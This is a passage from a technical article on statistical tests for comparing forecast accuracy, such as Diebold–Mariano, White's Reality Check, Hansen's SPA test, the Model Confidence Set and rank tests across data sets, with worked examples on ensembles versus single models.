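Coroneo and Iacone's test was the best overall for horizons above one step. With only 8 forecasts and strong autocorrelation, it also rejected 24% of the time, unless $m$ was the fourth root of $n$ instead of the cube root. For one-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected Diebold–Mariano test, which had about the right size and more power (82% against 66% with 16 forecasts). Fitting the forecasting models on 40 or 80 observations, instead of simulating the errors directly, hardly changed the results.

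In simulations, the corrected test often missed large differences in accuracy. With 64 one-step forecasts, it detected a doubling of the mean squared error 70% of the time. With 64 six-step forecasts and strong autocorrelation, it did so only 27% of the time.

An ensemble's advantage is usually much smaller than that, but a gain of a given size is easier to detect than it was in the simulation. The simulated forecasters made unrelated errors, while an ensemble and a single model miss many of the same shocks, which partly cancel in the differential. For example, a seed ensemble of ten members whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 has a mean squared error 9% below one member's. If the errors are normal, the differential between the ensemble and one of its members has a standard deviation of about 0.59 times the member's mean squared error. Detecting the 9% gain with 80% power at the 5% level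 would take about 330 one-step forecasts, which is less than a year of daily data but more than 27 years of monthly data.

### When the ensemble contains its rival

Researchers often compare an ensemble with one of its own members. Let $e_1$ be that member's error, $w$ its weight in the ensemble, and $e_g$ the error of the other members' combined forecast. The ensemble's error is $e_1+(1-w)(e_g-e_1)$, so under squared error the loss differential is

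$$d=2(1-w)\,e_1(e_g-e_1)+(1-w)^2(e_g-e_1)^2.$$

As $w$ approaches one, the two forecasts become identical, and $d$ and its variance shrink to zero. The table shows this for two unbiased forecasts with normal errors of variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The last column gives the value of $DM$ to expect from 50 one-step forecasts.

| Weight on the rival | Mean of $d$ | Standard deviation of $d$ | Typical $DM$ |
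|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.94 | −1.9 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.21 | −3.0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.022 | −3.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The equal-weight ensemble reduces squared error by 25%, yet it would often fail to reach significance with 50 forecasts. The ensemble that gives 99% of the weight to the member it is tested against reduces squared error by only 1%, but would usually reach significance by a wide margin. A significant result against a member therefore means little unless the paper also reports the size of the gain.

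With a fixed weight below one, the statistic is still well defined, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink together. Estimating the weight from data, as in stacking, creates a more serious problem. If the rival is the best available forecast, the ideal weight on it is one, and the estimated weight will be close to one or exactly one. Any remaining difference between the two forecasts is then mostly estimation noise, and the normal distribution may no longer describe the statistic.

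Econometricians call this the problem of nested and overlapping models. Two models are nested if one contains all the predictors of the other. Here, they overlap if the only predictors with real forecasting value are ones they share, or if none of the predictors has any. With the true parameters, such models would give the same forecasts, so the variance in the denominator tends to zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, simulated two regressions, each with a different useless predictor. With 100 observations for the first fit and 300 forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level rejected only 1.4% of the time. When the predictors were useful and equally good, it rejected 6–9% of the time. The test can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and the analyst does not know which case applies.

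Their solution is to add artificial noise. With $z_t$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\eta$ a small number that shrinks as the sample grows, the statistic becomes

$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum d_t+\eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum z_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2+\eta^2\,\frac1n\sum z_t^2}}.$$

If the real variance is large, the noise has little effect. If the variance has collapsed, the noise dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and their ratio is again close to standard normal. In the simulations this test rejected 4–7% of the time in both cases. It lost some power, with 78% against 95% in the smallest samples. Two researchers with the same data can also get different answers, because they draw different noise. Corradi and colleagues expect this to matter only for borderline results. They studied regressions rather than stacked ensembles, but the variance collapses for the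 same reason in both.

An older remedy for nested models is Clark and West's 2007 test. If the larger model's extra predictors are useless, its forecasts equal the smaller model's plus noise from estimating needless parameters. This noise raises the larger model's expected squared error by the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. Clark and West therefore subtract the squared gap from the larger model's squared error before comparing the two models.

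For an ensemble and its member, the squared gap is $(1-w)^2(e_g-e_1)^2$, so the adjustment removes exactly the second term of $d$. The remaining term is proportional to $1-w$, which cancels when we divide by the standard error, so the test gives the same result for every fixed weight below one. It now tests whether the other members should get any weight, rather than whether this ensemble is more accurate than its member. Harvey and colleagues describe a test of the same hypothesis, which they call forecast encompassing.

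The Clark–West test can favour an ensemble that forecasts worse than one of its members. Suppose an ensemble combines the rival forecast, whose errors have variance 1, with another forecast whose errors have variance 4, and the errors are uncorrelated. The optimal weight on the other forecast is 0.2. With equal weights, the ensemble has an expected squared error of 1.25, compared with the rival's 1, but the expected Clark–West differential is −1, which favours the ensemble. With enough data, the test would reject the null hypothesis. Clark–West is useful for deciding whether a member adds information, but it cannot support a claim that the ensemble is more accurate.

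### Comparing forecasts, models or methods

Diebold argues that much of this trouble comes from using the test for a purpose he and Mariano did not intend. They meant it to compare forecasts, but many econometricians use it to compare models. They fit two models to the first part of a sample, forecast the rest, and conclude from the errors which model is closer to the truth. To compare models, Diebold prefers methods that use the whole sample, because splitting it throws away data and therefore power. An $F$-test can test whether extra predictors belong in a linear regression, and the Akaike and Schwarz information criteria add a penalty for the number of parameters to a measure of fit. He still finds simulated forecasts useful for learning when and why one model did better, for example in recessions.

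Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, a reply to Diebold's paper, agree that the test is weak at detecting whether extra parameters are zero. But they defend it as protection against data mining, which means searching through many models for one that happens to fit. In their simulation, no predictor had any value. A single model with 4 predictors, fitted and scored on the same data, had a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin. On new data, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 models that use 4 of 20 predictors to have the same chance of finding one that did, because estimation errors worsen the forecasts of every needlessly complex model. The protection weakens if the test compensates large models for their complexity, as Clark and West's does.

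Diebold's alternatives are hard to apply to modern ensembles. Information criteria need a likelihood and a parameter count, and neither is very meaningful for a stack of neural networks and decision trees. Someone choosing an ensemble for practical use also wants to know how well it forecasts after training on limited data, rather than which model is true. Hansen and Timmermann consider out-of-sample tests justified for measuring that performance.

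The null hypothesis of Giacomini and White's test is that the two methods are equally accurate when they use their estimated parameters, with all the estimation error included. The usual model comparison instead defines its null hypothesis using the parameters' true or limiting values. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) gives the example of an interest rate whose effect on investment is real but so small that a forecaster does better to ignore it.

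Their test is also conditional: the hypothesis is that nobody could have predicted from past information which method would do better next. A common version uses the previous loss differential as that information. For one-step forecasts, Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, write it as a regression,

$$d_t=\alpha+\beta d_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

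with the null hypothesis that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero. A rejection can mean that one method is better on average, or that the lead changes hands in a predictable way. The test statistic comes from the averages of $d_t$ and $d_{t-1}d_t$, and has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in large samples. If the twelve differentials in the earlier example had come from one-step forecasts, it would be 4.0, with a p-value of 0.13. The $t$-test on the same numbers gave 0.020, so the broader hypothesis can make a difference in the mean harder to detect.

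Giacomini and White fit the models on a fixed-length window that moves forward with the forecast origin, so that estimation error does not vanish as data accumulate. Corradi and colleagues cite later work by Zhu and Timmermann showing that the null hypothesis can hold under this scheme only if the data satisfy a restrictive condition on how long dependence lasts. The Giacomini-White test still most closely matches a claim about a forecasting method, but its theory is less secure than it once seemed.

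Neither test is a good way to decide which method to use. Costantini and Kunst simulated short series of 50 and 100 values and chose between a simple model and a slightly more complex one. Picking whichever had the lower error on the second half of the data was hard to beat. Using the complex model only if its lead was also statistically significant made forecasts worse in many of their settings. The Giacomini–White test and the uncorrected Diebold–Mariano test did worst, because using them meant keeping the simple model even when it was clearly inadequate. An ensemble whose lead is not significant may still be the better choice if it takes little compute to run.

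The results of all these tests also depend on the period chosen for evaluation. Richter and Smetanina forecast the daily variance of IBM's share returns with two versions of a standard volatility model, which differed only in how they described extreme shocks. When they varied the start date of the evaluation, the Diebold–Mariano test found the first version significantly better for some dates, the second for others, and no significant difference for many. Hansen and Timmermann report that searching for a favourable start date can raise the rate of false rejections from 5% to more than 20%. Richter and Smetanina add that when the relative performance of two methods changes over time, the one that did better in the past may not do better in the future.

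### Adding seeds: the Loki results

Neural networks add another source of chance, because each training run gives different forecasts. *Lift Out, Kick In* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) deals with this in a way that others could copy. The paper introduces Loki, a model for series with known events such as holidays and promotions. Loki removes the estimated effects of past events from the history, forecasts the rest, and adds the effects of coming events. Loki is a single model, but the paper's procedure for dealing with differences between training runs would also work for an ensemble.

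On each of five data sets, they compared Loki with whichever of 18 other models had the lowest mean absolute error. With $S$ seeds, the loss differential at origin $o$ is

$$d_o=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(L_{\text{Loki},o,s}-L_{\text{rival},o,s}\right),$$

where each loss is an average over that origin's forecasts. They then ran a Diebold–Mariano test on the sequence of $d_o$, with a Bartlett-type variance estimator to allow for overlapping forecasts. The number of observations is the number of origins, so five seeds do not multiply it by five.

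Averaging losses over seeds estimates how well a single training run does, whereas averaging the forecasts would form a seed ensemble, which would probably do better than a single run.

| Data set | Rival | Reduction in error | Origins | Origins Loki won | p-value | Seeds Loki won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-Hailing | PatchTST | 3.0% | 178 | 80% | 0.010 | 5 of 5 |
| TaxiBJ | TFT | 5.3% | 20 | 80% | 0.20 | 4 of 5 |
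| M5 | XLinear | 6.0% | 1 | – | – | 5 of 5 |
| Rossmann | CEDAR | 11.7% | 162 | 98% | below 0.001 | 5 of 5 |
| Seoul Bike | TFT | 2.2% | 73 | 59% | 0.85 | 3 of 5 |

Loki had the lower error on every data set, but its lead was significant on only two. On M5, a collection of retail sales, it won with all five seeds and reduced the error by 6%, compared with 3% on Ride-Hailing. The larger reduction is not necessarily more convincing, because M5 had only one forecast origin. All five runs were tested on the same few weeks of sales, so they could all have benefited from the same lucky period. Variation over time can't be measured from one differential, so Zhu and colleagues rightly report no p-value.

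The number of seeds on which a method wins is weak evidence, even about training. If both methods were equally likely to win each run, five wins out of five would have a two-sided p-value of 0.06. The choice of which seeds to pair is also arbitrary.

Counting wins over origins can mislead too. On TaxiBJ, Loki won at 16 of 20 origins. A sign test, which counts only wins and assumes the origins are independent, would give a p-value of 0.012. The Diebold–Mariano test gave 0.20. Large losses at a few origins, or dependence between neighbouring ones, could explain the difference.

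The p-values leave out some of the variation due to random seeds. If the five Loki networks were unusually good, the differential would be lower at every origin, and we could not detect this from the variation between origins. Strictly, each p-value applies only to how these trained networks would compare in other periods. This hardly matters on Ride-Hailing, where Loki's error had a standard deviation of only 0.0003 across seeds and its lead was 0.0048. On Seoul Bike, the standard deviation was 0.021 and the lead only 0.007. The variance estimator may also make the p-values too small, since Harvey and colleagues found that the Bartlett estimator rejects too often with few forecasts. This is unlikely to change the result for Rossmann, and it would only weaken the evidence on TaxiBJ and Seoul Bike.

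None of these p-values applies to other series. The 162 Rossmann origins all come from one chain of drugstores, and a thousand more would only make the comparison on that chain more precise. Another retailer might have promotions that work differently, or no reliable calendar of events. For a claim about new data sets, Zhu and colleagues have five observations rather than the 434 origins in the table.

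## Testing the best of many candidates on one series

The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the analyst chose the two forecasters without looking at the test results. But a researcher may try thirty ensemble recipes, with different members, weights and training windows, and then compare only the most accurate one with a baseline. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls this data snooping, which means using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions about it. White compares it to a newsletter scam. Each week, the sender tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then keeps only the half that got the correct prediction. If the list starts with 1,024 people, 32 of them will have received only correct predictions after five weeks.

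Suppose all the recipes are exactly as good as the baseline, and the researcher runs a one-sided test on each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of $K$ recipes looks significantly better is $1-0.95^K$. But recipes that share members make similar errors, so their test statistics are correlated. The last row of the table gives the probability of at least one significant result when the test statistics are normal with a correlation of 0.9.

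| Recipes tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| Correlation 0.9 | 5% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 19% |

With thirty recipes, the false-positive rate could be between 5% and 79%, depending on how similar the recipes are. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tries. For thirty recipes, it would require a p-value below 0.0017 even if they were nearly identical, so it could miss a real improvement. White's test instead estimates from the data how similar the recipes are.

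### White's Reality Check

Let $g_{k,t}$ be the gain of recipe $k$ on forecast $t$, meaning the baseline's loss minus the recipe's loss. This is the loss differential with its sign reversed, so a positive gain favours the recipe. The null hypothesis is that even the best recipe has no real advantage, and the test statistic is the largest mean gain, scaled by the number of forecasts $n$:

$$H_0:\ \max_k E(g_k)\le 0,\qquad V=\max_k \sqrt n\,\bar g_k.$$

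No convenient formula gives the distribution of the largest of many correlated averages. White therefore approximates it with a bootstrap, which resamples the forecast dates:

1. Pick a date at random. Then either continue to the next date or, with probability $q$, jump to a new random one, until the resample has $n$ dates. After the last date in the data, continue from the first.
2. Compute every recipe's mean gain $\bar g_k^*$ over these dates.
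3. Subtract each recipe's actual mean gain and record the largest result, $V^*=\max_k\sqrt n\,(\bar g_k^*-\bar g_k)$.
4. Repeat this 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of the $V^*$ that are larger than $V$.

The resample consists of blocks of consecutive dates, averaging $1/q$ in length, which preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring forecasts. All recipes use the same dates, which preserves the correlation between recipes. The subtraction in step 3 imposes the null hypothesis by making every recipe exactly as good as the baseline on average.

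White tried the Reality Check on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of US share prices. The candidates were the 3,654 regressions that use three of 29 technical indicators, such as recent price trends. The baseline used only the average past return. Over 758 trading days, the best regression predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for the baseline. A test of this regression alone gave a p-value of 0.0036, while the Reality Check gave 0.20. When forecasts were scored by squared error instead, testing the best regression alone gave 0.11 and the Reality Check gave 0.37.

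If the 3,654 regressions had been independent, a p-value of 0.0036 for the best of them would not have been evidence of predictive skill, since about 13 of them should do that well by luck. The Reality Check's p-value of 0.20 is equivalent to picking the best of about 63 independent regressions. That number is far below 3,654 because the regressions shared so many indicators.

The Reality Check never gives a smaller p-value than a test of the best candidate alone, so White advises skipping the Reality Check if that simpler test is not significant. White also shows that a researcher, even at another institution, can later add new candidates to the search without the earlier forecasts. They need only the data, the baseline, the largest gain so far, the resampled maxima and the resampled dates. But the test corrects only for the candidates entered into it. A researcher who tried thirty candidates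 and enters only the best ten will get a p-value that is too small.

### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

Adding a hopeless candidate should not weaken the evidence for a good one, but in the Reality Check it can. Here are invented results for three recipes over 60 forecasts:

| Recipe | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Standard error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
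| Mean gain ÷ standard error | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.8 |

Suppose the mean gains of A, B and C in one resample are 0.7, 0.1 and −0.1. The Reality Check subtracts their actual means, which leaves 0.1, −0.2 and 0.8. The largest, 0.8, is more than A's actual gain of 0.6, so this resample counts as evidence that A's lead could be luck. But the 0.8 comes from C, which was worse than the baseline even in this resample.

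Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA), published in 2005, has the same null hypothesis but changes the calculation in two ways. It divides each gain by its standard error (studentises it), so that a recipe with erratic results no longer dominates the maximum. It also stops treating clearly poor recipes as equal to the baseline. If a recipe's ratio in the last row is below $-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which is −1.68 for 60 forecasts, the test does not subtract the recipe's mean gain, so its resampled gains stay around their actual, negative level.

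In the example, this applies to C. The studentised values in the resample are then $0.1/0.25=0.4$ for A, $-0.2/0.30=-0.67$ for B and $-0.1/0.50=-0.2$ for C. The largest, 0.4, is far below A's actual value of 2.4, so the resample no longer counts against A.

If the three mean gains are independent and normal, we can work out the p-values without a bootstrap:

| Test | A and B only | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
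| Reality Check | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| SPA test | 0.016 | 0.016 |

C alone makes the Reality Check's result insignificant but has practically no effect on the SPA test. The SPA test is therefore the better choice for a search over ensembles, which usually includes a few failures. The free Python package arch has functions for both tests and for the Model Confidence Set, described in its *Module Reference*.

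### Comparisons without a baseline

Sometimes there is no natural baseline, and the researcher wants to know which of several ensembles is best. A reasonable start is to test whether they differ at all. Mariano and Preve (2012), in *Statistical tests for multiple forecast comparison*, extended the Diebold–Mariano test to three or more forecasts. With $K$ forecasts, put the $K-1$ mean loss differentials between neighbours in the list into a vector $\bar d$, and let $\hat\Omega$ be the matrix of their estimated long-run variances and covariances. The statistic is

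$$S=n\,\bar d'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar d.$$

If all the forecasts are equally accurate, $S$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom in large samples. The order of the list generally does not affect the result. In Mariano and Preve's simulations, the false-rejection rate was reasonable in large samples but too high in moderate ones, and their small-sample correction only partly fixed this. One reason may be the number of variances and covariances to estimate, which is 435 for thirty recipes. That is a lot to estimate from a few hundred forecasts.

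Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, point out that this test cannot handle nested models, which is a serious limitation for stacked ensembles. They propose a version, based on the Giacomini–White test, that can.

A joint test can show that some forecasts differ but not which ones are better. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, turned tests of equality into a procedure for finding the best models:

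1. Start with all the candidates.
2. Test whether all the models in the set have the same expected loss.
3. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining models are the Model Confidence Set.
4. If it rejects, drop the worst model and return to step 2.

The usual test statistic is the largest difference between any two models in the set, measured in standard errors:

$$T_R=\max_{i,j}\left|\frac{\bar d_{ij}}{\text{standard error of }\bar d_{ij}}\right|,$$

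where $\bar d_{ij}$ is the mean loss of model $i$ minus that of model $j$. A block bootstrap provides the p-value. The model to drop is the one with the higher loss in the pair that produced the maximum.

Suppose a researcher wants a 90% confidence set from five ensembles, A to E, so each test uses the 10% level. The test on all five has a p-value of 0.01, so the procedure drops E. The test on the remaining four has a p-value of 0.04, so it drops D. The test on A, B and C has a p-value of 0.30, so the procedure stops with these three in the set. Software usually also reports a p-value for each model, which is the highest p-value among the tests up to and including the one that would eliminate it. This is 0.01 for E and 0.04 for D, so a 97% confidence set would also have included D.

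In large samples, the set contains all of the truly best models with a probability of at least 90%. Errors don't accumulate over the repeated tests because, with enough data, the procedure removes all the inferior models before any of the best ones. Once only the best models remain, the hypothesis that they are equally good is true, so the test has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it and removing one of them, and otherwise the procedure stops.

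The test's power determines how many inferior models also stay in the set. With few forecasts or very noisy losses, the test soon fails to reject, and the procedure stops with a large set. Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength, because a method that always selects one winner does not show how little the data support the choice. In the example, the data do not show which of A, B and C is best, but they do not show that the three are equally good either. A researcher could reasonably use the one that takes the least computation.

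A large final set can still be informative. In one application, Hansen and colleagues compared how well 25 regressions for the US central bank's interest rate fitted past data. The data did little to separate the regressions, but every one in the final set included the previous period's interest rate.

That result is reliable, but a programming error affected the paper's other application, on inflation forecasts, and some of its simulations. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) explain in *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”* that the program combined one test statistic with another's rule for dropping models, so some of the simulated sets included the best model too rarely. The corrigendum recommends $T_R$ over the paper's other statistic, which gives larger sets than necessary.

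### Ten models on 59 series

Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, reports results from these procedures on real series. 4Cast Lab is a free forecasting application that trains ten models, including a linear regression, a neural network and three kinds of ensemble (random forest, gradient boosting and stacking). It selects one model by cross-validation on the first 80% of a series and compares it with a naive baseline on the rest. The baseline is either the last observed value or the training mean, whichever did better on the training data. Gogas ran the application on 59 monthly series drawn at random from the M4 forecasting competition, with a median test period of 62 months.

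| Share of the 59 series | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected model had a lower error than the baseline | 69% | 69% | 61% | 36% |
| Its lead was significant (Diebold–Mariano test) | 44% | 47% | 39% | 8% |
| SPA test rejected | 47% | 56% | 51% | 29% |
| Reality Check rejected | 20% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Mean number of models in the 90% confidence set | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

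At a horizon of one month, the selected model beat the baseline on 69% of the series, but the difference was significant on only 44%. The wins on the other 25% could easily be luck, which a table of errors alone would not show. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test needs no correction for the search here, because the model was chosen before the test period was used. The SPA test and the Reality Check have a broader null hypothesis, that none of the ten models beats the baseline.

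This helps explain the results at 12 months, where the SPA test rejected on 29% of the series but the selected model was significantly better on only 8%. Some model often beat the baseline, but cross-validation had chosen a different one. According to Gogas, it sometimes chose a flexible model that was then applied to values outside the range of its training data. The SPA test may also reject too often at this horizon, because 62 overlapping 12-month forecasts cover only about five non-overlapping years.

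The Reality Check rejected far less often than the SPA test at every horizon, probably because some of the ten models were very poor. Many of the series had a trend, which decision trees cannot extrapolate. One month ahead, the random forest had an average MASE of 1.50 and gradient boosting 1.55, against 0.59 for the linear regression. Like recipe C in the invented example, these tree-based models probably had large and erratic losses, which the Reality Check recentres as if the models were as good as the baseline.

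On real series nobody knows which rejections are correct, so the SPA test's higher rejection rate could come from false alarms. Gogas checked this with 400 simulated series, using one-month forecasts and test periods of 60 months. In half of the series the target was a random walk, so no model could beat the last observed value except by chance. The other half contained a signal that could explain either 5% or 30% of the variance of the monthly changes.

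| Share of simulated series on which the rule indicated a success | Random walk (two designs) | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test period had a lower error than the baseline | 32%, 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Selected model significantly better (Diebold–Mariano test) | 0%, 1% | 5% | 36% |
| SPA test rejected | 1%, 5% | 9% | 43% |
| Reality Check rejected | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |

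The SPA test kept its false rejection rate at or below 5% and detected the strong signal in 43% of cases, while the Reality Check never rejected. This suggests that most of the gap between the two tests on the M4 series comes from the SPA test's greater power, at least for forecasts one month ahead. But even the SPA test missed more than half of the strong signals, so an insignificant result from 60 forecasts is only weak evidence that an ensemble doesn't help.

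The simulation also exposed an error in the application. When no model was ahead of the baseline, the SPA test's p-value should have been 1, but the program reported a value near 0, so the test wrongly rejected on 22% of the random-walk series in one design and 32% in the other. Earlier checks against other software had missed the error because they covered only cases in which some model was ahead. Gogas corrected it, and the tables above use the corrected test. Since a similar error appeared in the original paper on the Model Confidence Set, it seems wise to try any such program on simulated random walks before trusting it.

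The confidence sets on the M4 series contained between four and five of the ten models on average. The procedure could usually rule out about half, but not identify a winner. The baseline is not one of the ten, so every model in a set can be worse than the baseline. The smaller sets at 12 months therefore do not show that the models were more useful there.

An extreme case is the US unemployment rate, which Gogas forecast from 2010 to 2025. Twelve months ahead, gradient boosting had a root mean squared error of 1.61 percentage points, 19% below the baseline's 2.00, while the linear regression's was 2.32. Someone who had picked the best of the ten models on the test period could have reported that 19% improvement. But all ten stayed in the confidence set, and the p-value was 0.12 for the SPA test and 0.66 for the Reality Check. Although the test period had more than 180 forecasts, the jump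 in unemployment from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020 dominated the errors, and one such shock is not enough to establish which model is better in general.

None of these tests can correct for choices the researcher makes between runs. Gogas also ran the M4 comparison with the models forecasting the change in each series instead of its level. In one-month-ahead forecasts, the selected model then beat the baseline on 86% of the series, and significantly on 51%. Forecasting changes makes sense for series with a trend, and Gogas reports both versions. But a researcher who tried both and published only the better one would have searched through twenty candidates, while the SPA test would have corrected for ten. The tests also can't correct for trying several data sets and reporting only the one on which the ensemble wins.

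## Testing across many series and data sets

A researcher needs results from many data sets, with one error per method on each, to claim that an ensemble will also win on new ones. Researchers rarely have more than a few dozen data sets, and a difference of 0.05 in MASE may matter much more on one than on another. The most popular tests therefore replace the errors, or the differences between them, with ranks.

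The table below adds a tree-based model and a seasonal naive forecast to the invented example of eight data sets. The ranks in brackets run from 1 for the lowest error to 4 for the highest.

| Data set | Ensemble | Single model | Tree model | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 (1) | 0.62 (2) | 0.66 (3) | 0.81 (4) |
| 2 | 0.74 (2) | 0.75 (3) | 0.71 (1) | 0.90 (4) |
| 3 | 0.83 (1) | 0.88 (2) | 0.92 (3) | 0.97 (4) |
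| 4 | 0.97 (2) | 0.95 (1) | 0.99 (4) | 0.98 (3) |
| 5 | 1.06 (1) | 1.10 (2) | 1.11 (3) | 1.21 (4) |
| 6 | 1.22 (1) | 1.24 (2) | 1.30 (3) | 1.37 (4) |
| 7 | 1.35 (1) | 1.41 (3) | 1.39 (2) | 1.52 (4) |
| 8 | 1.68 (1) | 1.69 (2) | 1.78 (4) | 1.74 (3) |
| Average rank | 1.25 | 2.125 | 2.875 | 3.75 |

### Comparing two methods

The sign test only counts wins. If two methods are equally likely to win on each of $N$ independent data sets, the number of wins behaves like the number of heads in $N$ coin tosses. For a method with $w$ wins, more than half of the total, the two-sided p-value is

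$$p=2\sum_{i=w}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\frac{1}{2^N}.$$

The ensemble beats the single model on seven of the eight data sets, so a two-sided sign test gives $p=2\times(8+1)/256=0.070$. The test needs no assumption about the size of the errors, but it also doesn't use their size, so the ensemble's wins of 0.06 and 0.01 count the same.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some of this information. It ranks the differences by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and adds up the ranks of each method's wins. The statistic $T$ is the smaller of the two sums. For more than about 25 data sets, an analyst can compare

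$$z=\frac{T-\frac14N(N+1)}{\sqrt{\frac1{24}N(N+1)(2N+1)}}$$

with the normal distribution, and reject at the 5% level if $z$ is below −1.96.

In the example, the two differences of 0.01 get rank 1.5 each, the two of 0.02 get 3.5 each, and the rest get ranks 5 to 8. The single model's only win was by 0.02, so $T=3.5$, and the ensemble's sum is 32.5. If the null hypothesis is true, each difference is equally likely to favour either method, so all 256 patterns of wins are equally likely. In six of these the single model's sum is 3.5 or less, so the two-sided p-value is $2\times6/256=0.047$.

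The $t$-test on the same eight differences gave a p-value of 0.028, so the p-values from the three tests fall on both sides of the 5% threshold. The Wilcoxon result also depends on how we measure the differences. If we rank them as percentages of the single model's error, $T$ becomes 4 and the p-value becomes 0.055. A difference of 0.02 is a larger percentage of the single model's error on data set 4, where the single model leads, than on data set 6, where the ensemble leads.

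Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), the standard source of advice on these tests, recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two methods. Demšar has three objections to the $t$-test: it assumes that differences on different data sets are comparable in size, a few extreme data sets can distort it, and with fewer than about 30 data sets it needs normally distributed differences. Normality tests can't settle whether that last condition holds, because they have little power in small samples. The Wilcoxon test still assumes that larger differences matter more, but it makes no assumption about how much more.

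Demšar supported this advice with experiments on 40 real classification data sets. In each of 1,000 repetitions, he compared two classifiers on ten of these data sets. He could bias the selection towards data sets that suited one classifier, to imitate a researcher who wants to show that classifier's particular advantages. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the $t$-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than both.

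These experiments do not measure size or power, because nobody knows which null hypotheses are true on real data. The $t$-test should have more power when its assumptions hold, so Demšar takes the result as a hint that those assumptions often fail. The experiments also suggest that ten data sets are too few for a reliable decision. If a test rejects in 80% of the draws, two draws lead to the same decision only 68% of the time.

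Demšar labels the paper's table of critical values for the sign test as two-tailed, but the values match a one-tailed test. Under the table's values, 7 wins out of 8 and 11 out of 14 are both significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-values are 0.070 and 0.057.

Some researchers first run a significance test on each data set and count only the significant wins. Demšar argues that this makes the comparison less reliable. If one method beats another on 1,000 out of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, any single win could be due to luck, but not all of them.

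### Comparing several methods

With four methods there are six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would raise the chance of at least one false positive. The usual procedure starts with the Friedman test of whether the methods differ at all. If $k$ methods are equally good, each should have an average rank near $(k+1)/2$. The statistic measures how far the average ranks $R_j$ spread around that value:

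$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_jR_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

For the table, the squared average ranks sum to 28.41, so $\chi^2_F=4.8\times(28.41-25)=16.35$. In large samples this has a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the resulting test rejects too rarely, and proposed a correction:

$$F_F=\frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}=\frac{7\times16.35}{24-16.35}=15.0.$$

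This follows an $F$ distribution with $k-1$ and $(k-1)(N-1)$ degrees of freedom, here 3 and 21. The critical value at the 5% level is 3.07, so we reject the hypothesis that the four methods are equally good.

The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference,

$$CD=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

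The factor $q_\alpha$ grows with the number of methods. At the 5% level it is 1.960 for two methods, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten. For the table, $CD=2.569\times0.645=1.66$. Only the gap between the ensemble and the naive forecast, 2.5, is larger than this. The gap between the ensemble and the single model is 0.875, which would be significant only with at least 29 data sets.

Researchers often plot the average ranks on a line and use a bar to connect methods that do not differ significantly. The bar does not show that the methods are equally good, since that would require an equivalence test.

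Forecasters often use a similar graph, called multiple comparisons with the best. It usually gives each method an interval extending half a critical difference on either side of its average rank. A method is significantly worse than the best one if their intervals do not overlap. In the example, the ensemble's interval runs from 0.42 to 2.08 and the naive forecast's starts at 2.92, so the naive forecast is significantly worse. The tree model's interval starts at 2.05, which slightly overlaps the ensemble's, so the tree model is not significantly worse.

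Testing only whether one chosen method beats the others takes $k-1$ comparisons instead of $k(k-1)/2$. The Bonferroni correction, called the Bonferroni–Dunn test in this setting, compares every p-value with $0.05/(k-1)$. Holm's correction is more powerful and needs no further assumptions. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/(k-1)$, the next smallest with $0.05/(k-2)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects nothing more.

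Here is Holm's correction applied to Wilcoxon tests of the ensemble against each rival:

| Rival | $T$ | p-value | Holm threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Tree model | 2 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Single model | 3.5 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

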